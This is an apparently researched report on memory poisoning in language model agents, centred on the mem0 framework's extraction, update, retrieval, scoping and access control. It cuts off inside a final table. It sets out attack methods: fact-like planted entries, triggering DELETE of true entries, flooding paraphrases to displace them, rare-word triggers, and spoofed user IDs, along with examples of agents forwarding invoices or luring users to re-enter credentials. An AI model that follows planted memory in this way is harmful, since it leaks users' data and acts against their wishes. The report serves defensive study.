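# The security of shared memory in language model agents, with mem0 as the main case

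## What agent memory is, and how it can be attacked

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what happens next. The model takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of that output into actions, or tool calls, such as opening an email, searching the web, running code or moving a calendar appointment. It then returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts reasoning, planning, perception, memory and tool use among an agent's usual abilities.

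An agent keeps information between sessions in a memory store, which is a database or set of files outside the model. A personal assistant may have its own store, while a workplace agent may use a shared memory, which more than one user or agent can write to or read from. Developers can build either kind with an open-source framework such as mem0. A store lets an agent resume last week's project, but the agent can also act on text it saved last week from a web page written by a stranger.

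### Why a model forgets

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Any information the model needs about the current user or task must therefore be in its context window, the limited span of text it can process at once. Developers measure that span in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Once a conversation outgrows the window, older text drops out, and a new session starts without the text of the last one. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the framework, gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy. When the user asks for dinner ideas in the next session, a system without memory suggests chicken.

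Chhikara and colleagues list models with context windows from 128,000 tokens to ten million, and argue that longer windows only delay the problem. Months of conversation will outgrow any window, and a model is less likely to use a single remark about diet when it is buried under hours of talk about programming. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a window of any length does not carry its contents over into the next conversation.

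An agent's memory has to be stored outside the model's context window and retrieved when it is relevant. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this design. It treats the context window like a computer's main memory and the outside store like its disk, and the model itself moves information between the two.

### How an outside store works

Writing to memory usually begins with extraction, in which a language model selects what to keep from an exchange and rewrites it as short entries, such as "User is vegetarian and avoids dairy". An embedding model then turns each entry into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that serve as coordinates. The embedding model is trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other.

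Retrieval uses the same coordinates. When a new request arrives, the system computes its embedding q and compares it with the embedding e of each entry, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. In top-k similarity search, the system ranks the entries by this score and copies the text of the best k, perhaps five or ten, into the model's context alongside the request. The request "What should I cook tonight?" shares no words with the entry about dairy but is close to it in meaning, so the search has a good chance of returning that entry.

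That score does not reflect whether an entry is true or who wrote it. Because the search returns only k entries, whether it returns a given entry depends on what else is in the store.

Some agents load memory without searching it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies two agent systems that differ in this respect. Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context, whenever a session starts. OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. An entry in Hermes therefore reaches the model in every later session, while the same entry in OpenClaw may go unread.

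Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put the whole cycle into two lines. Let Mₜ be the state of memory after session t, xₜ the user's request in that session and τₜ the full record of the session. Then

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here ρ is retrieval, which selects the context cₜ from what earlier sessions stored, and U is all the extraction, merging and rewriting that follows a session. The important part for security is τₜ, which contains the user's words, the agent's replies, and every web page, message and file that the agent's tools returned. Text written by outsiders is therefore a regular input to U, the function that writes memory.

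### Memory is not a document collection

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks similar to agent memory. A system searches a collection of documents, often with embeddings and top-k search, and puts the best passages into the context. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two by where the content comes from. Classical RAG searches static, externally maintained sources, whereas agent memory accumulates from the agent's own interactions. They concede that this distinction has become less clear, since some retrieval systems now update themselves during use and researchers in both fields count these systems as part of their own field.

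To corrupt a document collection, an attacker has to get a document into it, but to corrupt an agent's memory it may be enough to put text where the agent will read it, because the agent writes the entries itself. That writing step can also spoil the attack. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that extraction discards material that seems unimportant, splits unrelated statements into separate entries and rewords what remains. A malicious sentence that would survive intact in a document collection may never reach memory, or may reach it in a form that no longer works. The paper criticises earlier attack research for treating the two kinds of store as equivalent. The criticism is fair, and it affects how any success rate in this field should be read. When researchers write the harmful entry straight into the database, their result doesn't show whether a working memory system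 would have stored it.

### What agents remember

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory by content. *Factual memory* holds statements about the user or the world, such as the user's diet. *Experience memory* records what the agent did and how it turned out. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) gives the example of a trade that lost money after following a mean-reversion strategy (a bet that a price will return to its average). *Procedural memory* holds reusable steps for a task, such as setting up a data pipeline by copying the code, fetching the configuration file and starting the program. Developers increasingly store such procedures as "skills", which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes as readable files that different agents and models can share.

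Hu and colleagues classify memory differently, filing skills under experience and giving temporary working memory its own category. The division by Dash and colleagues is useful here because it tracks how directly an entry shapes behaviour. An agent uses facts in its reasoning, while a procedure gives it steps to follow.

Nearly the same text can be used to attack an agent that stores experiences and one that writes its own skills. In one example, a file contains what looks like the log of a successful pipeline set-up, but one step fetches the configuration from an address the attacker controls. An agent that stores experiences keeps the log as a precedent and repeats the step on the next similar job. An agent that writes its own skills turns much the same log into a set-up procedure, and the malicious step runs whenever the agent uses that procedure.

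### From prompt injection to memory poisoning

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the threat early and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing Chat. The attack is possible because a model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one continuous text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and content to read.

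Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content, called a planted entry, into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its top ten for agentic applications. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry says the problem is that agents carry untrusted input forward instead of only processing it.

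Yang and colleagues use an example email to distinguish the two attacks. The email falsely claims that the user likes outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on this claim may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, even after the email has left the context.

The attacker in the second case had to succeed only once. When a later invoice is misdirected, the session contains no suspicious email for a filter to catch, only a short note about the user's preferences. Lin and colleagues conclude that a detector examining one session at a time cannot observe both the planting of the entry and the harm it causes. Provenance, a record of where an entry came from and who or what wrote it, would help connect the two, but Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking it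 in current systems.

The two attacks overlap because indirect prompt injection is one way to plant an entry, but in a shared store, a member of the group can also plant one simply by talking to the agent. The planted text does not have to resemble an instruction. Dash and colleagues describe a network guide that presents re-entering one's credentials at a certain web address as standard procedure for staying connected. The agent saves this as a useful fact.

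Lin and colleagues also suggest that many slightly biased entries could accumulate and shift an agent's behaviour before any single entry looks bad enough to trigger a safety filter, so checking entries one by one would miss the problem.

### What an attack needs, and how researchers count it

A planted entry can do harm only if the memory system stores it, a later request retrieves it, and the agent follows it. Dash and colleagues divide these steps slightly differently. They treat causing a write and controlling what it contains as separate goals, and combine retrieval and influence into one.

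An attack can fail at each step. Extraction may drop the content or reword it until it no longer works. A stored entry may never rank among the top k for anything the user asks. Even if the planted entry reaches the model's context, the model may still do what the user wanted. To make retrieval more likely, some attackers attach a trigger, a word or phrase that causes the system to retrieve the entry when a later request contains it. A good trigger also keeps the entry from being retrieved for other requests, which makes discovery less likely.

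Three rates correspond to these steps:

- The *storage rate* is the share of attack attempts after which the planted content is in the memory store.
- The *retrieval rate* is the share of later requests for which the system retrieves a planted entry.
- The *follow rate* is the share of later requests on which the agent does what the planted entry asks.

If the entry can act only through memory, the chance that it succeeds on a given later request is a product:

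P(followed) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

An attack with three steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds about half the time. A percentage for a later step therefore depends on which cases it counts. A follow rate among stored cases ignores failures at the first step, and one among retrieved cases ignores failures at the first two. Lin and colleagues caution against confusing a conditional activation rate like these with the success rate of an attack from end to end.

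Researchers have not agreed on names for these quantities. "ASR" (attack success rate) has a different meaning in each of three central papers. The table translates the labels used in MPBench (a benchmark by Dash and colleagues), MemPoison (an attack by Wang and colleagues), and MemoryDojo (a benchmark by Yang and colleagues).

| Work | Storage rate | Retrieval rate | Follow rate | What "ASR" means |
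|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench (Dash and colleagues) | ASR | no separate figure | RSR, among stored cases only | storage rate |
| MemPoison (Wang and colleagues) | ISR | RSR@1 | ASR, on requests with the trigger | follow rate |
| MemoryDojo (Yang and colleagues) | ISR | RSR | BRT, over all later tasks | effect in the session where the content was planted |

MPBench's retrieval success rate (RSR) is easy to misread because it is based on the agent's answer in a follow-up session and counts only cases where storage had already succeeded. When the attack on OpenClaw was a plain command to remember something, RSR was 44.23%, but storage had succeeded in only 18.25% of attempts, so the full attack worked about 8% of the time.

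Other papers add their own labels. *MEMSAD* (2026) uses "ASR-R" for the rate at which planted entries are retrieved, so it is a retrieval rate despite its name. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) uses "C-ASR" for attack success in a later session and attaches the number of harmless interactions that came in between.

Even after translation, the figures are only roughly comparable, because the papers differ in what they accept as a success and in which later requests they count. For storage, Wang and colleagues require both the trigger and the harmful content to survive, whereas Yang and colleagues also accept a fragment of the original meaning. When measuring later requests, Wang and colleagues count only those that contain the trigger, and Dash and colleagues ask a follow-up question on the topic of the planted entry. Both choices raise the attack's success rate. Yang and colleagues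 count every task after the planting, including tasks that give the entry no occasion to act, which lowers the rate. They also report BR, the share of whole runs in which the attack worked at least once. If an entry takes effect on one of twenty later tasks, its run counts as a full success under BR but scores 5% under BRT.

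## How mem0 stores, updates and retrieves information

Mem0 runs between an application and a database. The application passes each exchange to mem0, where a language model turns it into entries. In the design published in 2025, the model could also rewrite and delete older entries. Since April 2026, it has only added new ones. An attack that works on one design may fail on the other, so security results should state which version of mem0 was tested.

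### The 2025 pipeline

Extraction starts when a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user and the assistant's reply. Chhikara and colleagues give the model three inputs: a summary S of the whole conversation, the recent messages R (ten in their experiments), and the new pair, mₜ₋₁ and mₜ. These form the prompt P, from which the extraction function φ produces a set of candidate facts:

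P = (S, R, mₜ₋₁, mₜ)

φ(P) = {ω₁, ω₂, …, ωₙ}

The facts should come only from the new pair of messages. The summary and the recent messages help the model interpret that pair, since a remark like "I've given that up" is unclear on its own. A separate process refreshes the summary from time to time, so extraction doesn't have to wait for an update.

The update step handles one candidate fact at a time. Mem0 fetches the ten existing entries whose embeddings are closest to the candidate and puts them in front of a language model. Chhikara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for both steps. The model chooses one of four operations:

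- ADD creates a new entry when no existing entry has the same meaning.
- UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing entry.
- DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

Pseudocode in the paper's appendix sets out the choice of operation as a sequence of tests. A fact unlike anything in the store leads to ADD. If the fact resembles an existing entry, the pseudocode first checks whether it contradicts that entry, which leads to DELETE, and then whether it adds detail, which leads to UPDATE. Any other fact leads to NOOP. The running system does not test for contradiction separately, because the language model picks the operation in a single judgement.

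Suppose a user tells her assistant that she is vegetarian, repeats it a week later, and some months later says that she now eats fish. The last message could lead to three different operations, depending on how the model interprets it. The table follows the pseudocode literally.

| What the user says | Candidate fact | Operation | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm vegetarian." | User is vegetarian | ADD | 1: User is vegetarian |
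| "No meat for me, remember." | User does not eat meat | NOOP | 1: User is vegetarian |
| "I eat fish now." | User now eats fish | DELETE, if the model sees a contradiction | Empty |
| | | UPDATE, if it sees an added detail | 1: User now eats fish |
| | | ADD, if it sees a separate fact | 1: User is vegetarian; 2: User now eats fish |

DELETE leaves the store empty because in the pseudocode it removes the old entry without writing the new fact. The assistant then has no record of her diet and may suggest chicken. UPDATE is slightly better, but it replaces the old text with the new, so the store no longer records that she avoids meat. It makes this replacement only if the new fact has more "information content", which the pseudocode does not define. The best entry would be "User is vegetarian but eats fish". The paper's prose description of UPDATE allows this merged entry, provided the model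 writes it.

This version retrieves entries with the similarity search described earlier. Chhikara and colleagues included the retrieved entries and their timestamps in the prompt for answering questions, and instructed the model to prefer the most recent entry when entries conflict.

Some developers reject extraction altogether. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemMachine* that calling a language model on every message lets small errors build up until the stored facts drift from what people said. Their system stores the raw conversation, splits it into sentences for searching, and links each sentence to its original message. They work for a competitor of mem0, but the fish example shows how the drift could start.

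### The graph variant

Chhikara and colleagues also built a version of mem0 that stores memory as a graph. Its nodes are entities, such as people, places and events, and each has a type, an embedding and a creation time. A relation connects two nodes to form a triplet, such as (Alice, lives in, San Francisco).

To write to the graph, mem0 first calls a language model twice, once to list the entities in the text and once to work out how they relate. For each new triplet of two entities and a relation, mem0 looks for existing nodes whose embeddings are similar enough to those of the entities, reuses any it finds and creates the rest. A language model then checks whether the new relation conflicts with old ones. If it does, mem0 marks the old relation as invalid but keeps it in the graph, so that the system can still answer questions about the past. The vegetarian user would have an invalid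 relation to a vegetarian diet and a valid one to eating fish.

The published code didn't always work like this. Mem0's release notes for version 1.0.8, dated 26 March 2026, list a fix that made the code "soft-delete" graph relations instead of deleting them outright. Less than three weeks later, the developers removed the external graph store from the open-source package.

Mem0 searched the graph in two ways. In the entity method, it picked out the entities in a request, found their nodes and followed every relation leading into or out of them. A question about Alice would bring up her city, her job and her friends. In the triplet method, it turned the whole request into one embedding, compared it with the text of every triplet, and returned those above a set similarity threshold, most similar first. The entity method suited questions about a particular person or thing, while the triplet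 method also worked for broad questions that named no one.

### The LOCOMO results and the dispute with Zep

Chhikara and colleagues tested both versions on LOCOMO, a benchmark of ten long conversations between two people. Each conversation has about 26,000 tokens and comes with about 200 questions. A system processes the conversation and then answers the questions from memory. A language model marks each answer correct or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The team ran each method ten times and averaged the scores. They also measured p95 latency, the time within which 95% of answers arrived.

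| Method | Marked correct | Tokens retrieved or read | p95 latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in context | 72.90% | 26,031 | 17.12 s |
| Mem0, graph variant | 68.44% | 3,616 | 2.59 s |
| Mem0 | 66.88% | 1,764 | 1.44 s |
| Zep | 65.99% | 3,911 | 2.93 s |
| OpenAI's memory | 52.90% | 4,437 | 0.89 s |

The paper's headline claims come from this comparison. Mem0 scored 26% higher than OpenAI's memory in relative terms. Compared with putting the whole conversation into the context, it cut p95 latency by 91% and token use by more than 90%, but its accuracy was six points lower. Adding the graph improved answers about time (58.13% against 55.51% without it) but lowered accuracy on questions that combine facts from several sessions (47.19% against 51.15%), where one might expect a graph to help.

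Part of mem0's gain over OpenAI comes from missing dates in OpenAI's memories. The mem0 team had no programming interface to ChatGPT's memory, so they pasted in each conversation and asked ChatGPT to write memories with timestamps. Most of the memories lacked timestamps, and OpenAI's memory scored only 21.71% on questions about time. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, counts 321 such questions among the 1,540 in the four categories that the mem0 paper scored. Without those 321 questions, mem0's relative gain falls from 26% to about 14%.

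These counts also help compare mem0 with Zep, a rival memory system that stores facts in a graph with dates. The largest category has 841 questions, more than half the total. If this is the category the paper labels "open-domain", weighting the category scores by these counts gives the paper's overall scores for both systems exactly. Zep scored 76.60% in "open-domain" and mem0 scored 72.93%. If so, Zep did better on most of the benchmark and lost overall because of the smaller categories.

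Zep's developers disputed their score. Their *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* lists three errors in how Mem0, the company behind the framework, set up the test. Mem0 gave both speakers the role of "user", so Zep probably treated them as one person. It added timestamps to the message text instead of using the field meant for them. It also ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which made Zep look slower.

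Zep first claimed that its system scored 84% when set up correctly. Mem0's co-founder replied in a public GitHub issue of 8 May 2025, which Tanguturi quotes, that the score must be calculated by dividing the correct answers in the four valid categories by the number of questions in those categories. Mem0's recount gave Zep 58.44%, according to a comparison by Atlan, a software vendor. Zep acknowledged a calculation error and revised its score to 75.14%, still about 10% higher in relative terms than that of mem0's graph variant.

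Each company scored its own product against a competitor's, and later work by other developers has not settled the matter. *MemStrata* (2026), a preprint about another memory system, reports a score of 59.29% for a fixed version of Zep, or 62.53% when the grader also consults the original conversation. The same change in grading raised MemStrata's own score from 78.25% to 90.91%, although its answers were the same. That increase is larger than the lead Zep claims over mem0.

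The judge is another weak point. The prompt in the mem0 paper tells it to be "generous" and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* reports that the benchmark's judge accepted up to 63% of intentionally wrong answers, and that 6.4% of the answer key was wrong. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) says that some questions test reasoning more than memory, so a score partly depends on how well the answering model reasons.

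Both Zep and Tanguturi point out that LOCOMO has no questions about facts that later change. This is LOCOMO's most important gap for the security of mem0, because the benchmark therefore never directly tested whether mem0's update step replaces the right entry, keeps what is still true, or deletes something it should have kept.

The competing scores were higher in 2026. Zep's *The mem0 alternative* claims 94.7% on LOCOMO for Zep and 91.6% for mem0, while Mem0 gives itself 92.5% and marks Zep's figure as "claimed". Mem0's figure is for its paid hosted service. Mem0 says in the framework's README that this service includes proprietary optimisations missing from the open-source package, and that the tests allowed up to 200 retrieved entries per question. The package returns 20 by default. *LoCoMo*, by Hebb Mind, another competitor, reports that Mem0's public test code does not reproduce the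 91.6%.

### Mem0 since April 2026

Version 2.0.0 of the Python package, released on 14 April 2026, replaced the pipeline. Mem0's *SDK & Tools* (2026), the project's release notes, calls the new method "ADD-only extraction", and version 2.0.10 of 27 June 2026 still uses it. A language model reads the new messages and writes new entries in one call, with no second call to compare them with old entries and decide what to change. The code adds each new entry unless its text exactly matches an existing one, so the store keeps growing.

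The vegetarian user now ends up with two entries, "User is vegetarian" and "User now eats fish". The newer entry can link to the one it supersedes. The hard part has moved from writing to retrieval, because the system has to find both entries and the answering model has to infer how they relate.

Applications can still change or remove Mem0 entries through explicit `update()` and `delete()` calls, but a model no longer does so automatically after reading a conversation. According to Mem0's migration guide, the new algorithm does not reprocess entries from earlier versions, so upgrading leaves any errors or planted entries in place.

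The new version also changes how mem0 handles the agent's own statements. When an agent confirms that it has done something, mem0 stores that information "with equal weight", according to the README. This makes sense for an assistant that needs to remember which flight it booked, but it also means that an agent's mistake can become an entry as easily as a user's words.

Retrieval no longer relies on embeddings alone. The score now combines several signals:

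- *Semantic similarity* compares embeddings, as before.
- *Keyword matching* uses BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.
- An *entity boost* raises entries connected to people, places or things named in the request. Mem0 keeps these entities in a second collection next to the entries, which replaces the old graph.

The release notes also mention a boost based on time. By default, a search returns at most 20 entries (the limit used to be 100) and drops those that score below 0.1. Since version 2.0.5, developers can have mem0 show how each part contributed to an entry's score.

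Which signals apply depends on the database mem0 uses. As of version 2.0.5, mem0 had no keyword search for nine of the supported databases, including the popular Chroma and FAISS. It fell back to embeddings alone for these, and did so without a warning before that version. A planted entry could rank high in one installation and low in another running the same version of mem0, so a test report should name the database as well as the version.

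Mem0 also describes a feature called memory decay, which ranks entries higher if the agent has used them recently and lower if it has not. Mem0 states that the feature never deletes or hides an entry.

Each entry carries metadata along with its text. The release notes name these fields:

- identifiers for the user, the agent and the run, which set the entry's scope;
- a hash of the text (a short code that changes if the text does) and the times of creation and last update;
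- `actor_id` and `attributed_to`, which record whose statement it was;
- `linked_memory_ids`, the links between newer and older entries;
- an optional expiry date.

These fields provide some provenance, but not enough to trace an attack, because none of them identifies the web page or email behind an entry. If an agent reads a stranger's email and repeats its contents to the user, the record may attribute them to the agent. Developers can attach their own metadata to record the source. Provenance is even less reliable for older entries, because mem0 did not preserve the original `actor_id` through updates until version 1.0.9, released on 28 March 2026.

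### What the design means for an attacker

Extraction may drop or reword hostile text, but an attacker can adapt by writing something that looks like a fact about the user. Extraction then helps the attack by removing the context that might have made a reader suspicious.

Hostile text that never becomes an entry could still enter the conversation summary. The 2025 pipeline gives the model this summary whenever it extracts facts from later messages, so the hostile text could affect how the model interprets those messages long after the original has left the ten-message window.

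The 2025 update step carries a different risk because it can delete true information. Suppose the store contains "User is allergic to peanuts", and the agent reads a document that claims the user has outgrown the allergy. If the model extracts that claim and treats it as a contradiction, it may choose DELETE for the stored entry. The attacker doesn't need access to the database or the exact wording of the entry. The false claim only has to be close enough in meaning for the true entry to be among the ten given to the model.

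Under the published pseudocode, that attack removes the true entry without adding a false one, so a scan of the store for suspicious text would find nothing. The storage and retrieval rates would both be zero even though the attack worked. To detect it, a tester would have to check whether the true entries are still in the store. Mem0 keeps a history of changes that could help an investigator, but before version 1.0.8 it recorded deletions without a timestamp.

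ADD-only extraction prevents this particular attack. A false claim about the allergy would now be stored alongside the true entry, so the attacker would need the agent to believe the false one. That would be easier if a developer has kept the rule in the 2025 answering prompt to prefer the most recent entry. An attacker could also push the true entry out of the search results by adding twenty differently worded versions of the claim, since mem0 skips only exact repeats. If the agent can call `delete()` itself, an attacker could again get the true entry removed.

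The new ranking may also make triggers more effective. An invented code word has little meaning for an embedding model to capture, but BM25 gives rare words extra weight. A planted entry that contains the code word would rank higher for requests that also contain it, if extraction kept the word and the database supports keyword search.

Keeping old entries should make recovery easier, because the true entries are still in the store, but the links between entries can complicate it. Since version 2.0.4, the client for mem0's hosted service has had an option called `delete_linked`, which removes an entry together with all the older ones it superseded. The option is off by default and is meant to stop outdated facts from coming back. If a planted entry has superseded true ones, an administrator who deletes it with this option on will delete the true entries too.

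## How users and agents come to share one memory

A team might add an assistant to its chat channel so that everyone can ask it about the same project. If the assistant kept a separate memory for each member, they would each have to tell it the launch date. With a shared memory, one person mentions the date and the assistant can use it when a colleague asks.

Developers also share memory between agents that divide a job, such as one that researches suppliers and one that pays them. One person's tools can share memory too, so that someone who plans a program in Claude Desktop and writes it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, doesn't have to explain the project twice. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), recommends shared memory when several users or agents need common knowledge, provided there are explicit rules for scope, provenance, updates and deletion.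 An agent with a shared memory acts on text that its current user may never have seen.

### What sharing gains and costs

The gain from shared memory is clear when each agent knows only part of what the user needs. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, divided a job among three agents. One recorded an invented user's preferences, another recorded the user's current task, and a third answered vague questions such as "What should I focus on next?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o as the answering model, the answers scored 4.69 for using the user's preferences when the agents shared memory entries and 1.05 when they didn't.

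The paper labels the second condition as mem0 and attributes the difference to its own system's handling of write order and user identity. But Lum and Zhang had set mem0 to keep each agent's entries private, so the answering agent had nothing to read. The low score therefore mostly reflects the lack of sharing rather than the quality of mem0. A more informative comparison, which put the user's full details into every prompt, scored 4.61. This was about the same as shared memory, but answers took 19.2 seconds on average instead of 7.5.

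Sharing memory works less well between agents that run on different models. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics and programming problems, turned the attempts into notes, and gave the notes to the same model or a different one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 (mathematics), on HumanEval (programming), and on average across these and two other benchmarks.

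| Model solving the problems | Memory it used | MATH500 | HumanEval | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.2 | 42.7 | 57.1 |
| | Its own | 60.0 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B's | 50.6 | 34.1 | 55.0 |
| | MemCollab | 67.0 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.4 | 29.3 | 41.7 |
| | Its own | 29.2 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B's | 18.8 | 34.1 | 36.3 |
| | MemCollab | 42.4 | 48.8 | 53.9 |

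Qwen2.5-32B is the strongest of the three models, yet both smaller models did worse on average with its notes than with no memory. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the larger model's notes than with its own. Chang and colleagues think the notes mix useful knowledge with the habits of the model that wrote them, such as its usual way of solving a problem.

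MemCollab tries to separate the two. It gives the same problem to several models, compares a preferred attempt with the others, and saves the difference in a shared store as a rule about what to do and what to avoid. When a model faces a new problem, MemCollab selects rules from the same category of task, then keeps only those from comparisons in which that model took part.

Some of the improvement comes simply from comparing attempts, even when one model made them all. With a memory built by comparing several of its own attempts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.5%, which accounts for most of the rise from 59.8% to 71.6%. The same procedure gave Llama-3-8B only 45.0%, no better than its ordinary notes, so that model's improvement came from adding the second participant.

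The problem also affects newer models. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write notes on questions that require several facts. Each model then answered from its own notes and from those of the other six. F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, were higher when models used their own notes than when they used other models' notes, by 13.7 points on the HotpotQA benchmark and 25.9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. Each test used only 34 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

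The team then trained two small language models, one to rewrite notes before storage and the other to adapt them to the model about to read them. This removed the gap and nearly doubled the average F1 on both benchmarks. On HotpotQA it reached 57.3, compared with 29.7 before, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it reached 75.1, compared with 38.8. In a separate comparison on HotpotQA, the system scored 65.8 and mem0 scored 52.5, but mem0 stored only evidence for the current question, so the result doesn't measure its long-term memory.

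Better translation may also help an attacker. Yang, Shen and colleagues warn that their system could preserve incorrect content and rephrase it in a more authoritative form. A planted entry that one model wrote might have less effect on another because of the mismatch between the two models, and a translator would remove that accidental protection.

### How mem0 sets an entry's scope

An application that uses mem0 sets an entry's scope by attaching identifiers to it. Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* describes four for the hosted service:

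- `user_id` stands for a person or account, and suits lasting facts such as dietary restrictions.
- `agent_id` stands for a particular agent, and suits information about how it should work.
- `app_id` stands for an application, and helps a company keep its partners' products apart.
- `run_id` stands for a session or a temporary job, such as a support ticket.

The self-hosted server organises memory by user, agent and session. In the hosted service, a program can attach any combination of identifiers when it adds a conversation, and mem0 leaves the others empty.

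To search, the program sends a filter that combines conditions with AND, OR or NOT. An AND filter for Alice and ticket 9241 returns entries that match both, and OR returns entries that match either. An asterisk matches any non-empty value. A ready-made filter in Mem0's *Memory Filters* uses an asterisk for `user_id` to list the entries of all users.

Leaving an identifier out of a search on mem0's hosted service narrows the results. If the program specifies only `user_id: alice`, mem0 returns only entries whose agent, application and session fields are empty. If the program had stored "User is vegetarian" under Alice with ticket 9241 as the session, a later search for Alice alone would miss that entry. The developer could find it by adding an asterisk for the session, but the search would then cover all of Alice's sessions, including any in which she asked the agent to read a stranger's document.

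If a program attaches both a user identifier and an agent identifier to a conversation, mem0's hosted service stores separate records for the user and the agent. No record carries both identifiers, so an AND filter for Alice and her travel agent returns nothing. Mem0 recommends an OR filter instead. But the agent's records carry no user identifier, so the OR filter can also return what the agent retained from conversations with another user, Bob. A developer who switches to OR to find Alice's missing records may accidentally create a memory that she and Bob share.

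### Filters and access control

A filter selects entries by the identifiers in a request and relies on the calling program to supply the right identifiers. With access control, the server checks a credential, such as a password or key, and decides which entries the holder may read or change.

Suppose a program is serving Bob but sends Alice's `user_id` by mistake. A filter returns Alice's entries. A server with access control for each user would refuse the request because the credential belongs to Bob. If the program lets a language model choose the identifier, a hostile web page might cause the model to choose Alice's, and a filter could not detect this.

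Mem0's hosted service checks an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to a project. Inside the project, the program chooses the identifiers and can use the asterisk to list every user's entries. The key keeps outsiders out of the project, but a company that serves all its users through one key relies on filters to keep each user's entries separate.

The self-hosted server also checks credentials by default. Mem0's *REST API Server* describes login tokens for people and API keys for programs, and states that each key "inherits" the scope of the user who created it. That user is an account on the server's dashboard. The `user_id` of an entry is a label that the program still puts in each request, so the key's scope does not by itself give each user a separate memory.

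In June 2026, the mem0 developer kartik-mem0 made a code change titled *fix(server): harden self-hosted server*, which reserved several operations for administrators, including bulk deletion and listing all entries without a filter. Anyone with a valid credential could still read entries with a filter, and the change did not restrict adding entries. An employee with an ordinary key could apparently read a colleague's entries, or plant one among them, by putting the colleague's `user_id` in the request.

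Older servers offered less protection. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-59283 · Pypi · Mem0Ai* (2026), version 1.0.0 let callers add entries without any credential, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) reports the same flaw for deletion. Later versions checked credentials but did not always check what their holders were allowed to do. According to *CVE-2026-49948* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, anyone with a valid key could redirect the server's model traffic to their own machine before the June change.

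When developers run mem0 as a package inside their own program, no separate server checks credentials. They can still control access by having the program log the user in, take the `user_id` from that login, and prevent the model from changing it. The filter is then as reliable as the program that supplies the `user_id`.

### One memory for several tools

Mem0 also offers OpenMemory, a server that gives several tools access to one person's memory. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. As Mem0 described it in November 2025, any compatible client can connect, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf, and call four operations:

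- `add_memories` stores new entries.
- `search_memory` finds relevant ones.
- `list_memories` shows everything in the store.
- `delete_all_memories` clears it.

In Mem0's example, a developer defines the requirements for a project in Claude Desktop, builds the project in Cursor and fixes errors in Windsurf. Each tool reads what the others have stored, so they never exchange messages. If Cursor stores a false instruction from a code repository, Claude Desktop may retrieve it the next day without opening the repository. The developer might not think to trace the instruction to another program.

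OpenMemory's original version keeps the store on the user's computer, and Mem0 has added a hosted version. Local storage keeps the entries out of Mem0's cloud, but a connected tool can still write a harmful entry. A dashboard lets the user inspect entries and control which clients have access. That control depends on the server checking who is calling. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59705* (2026) reports that OpenMemory's API did not check callers' identities, and that an attacker could supply any `user_id` to read, write or delete that user's entries.

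### An example with two agents

A company might have a research agent that reads suppliers' web pages and a payment agent that pays their invoices. Two employees, Alice and Bob, use both agents. The company could give each agent a private store, give each employee one store that serves both agents, or put everything into one company-wide store. In mem0, the payment agent would search by its own `agent_id`, the employee's `user_id`, or one identifier that the whole company uses, respectively.

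| Store | Whose content can reach the payment agent through memory |
|---|---|
| Private to the payment agent | Alice and Bob, through what they tell the payment agent; suppliers, through the invoices it reads |
| Alice's, shared by both agents | Alice, through what she tells either agent; suppliers whose invoices the payment agent handles for her; anyone who can put text on a page that the research agent reads for her |
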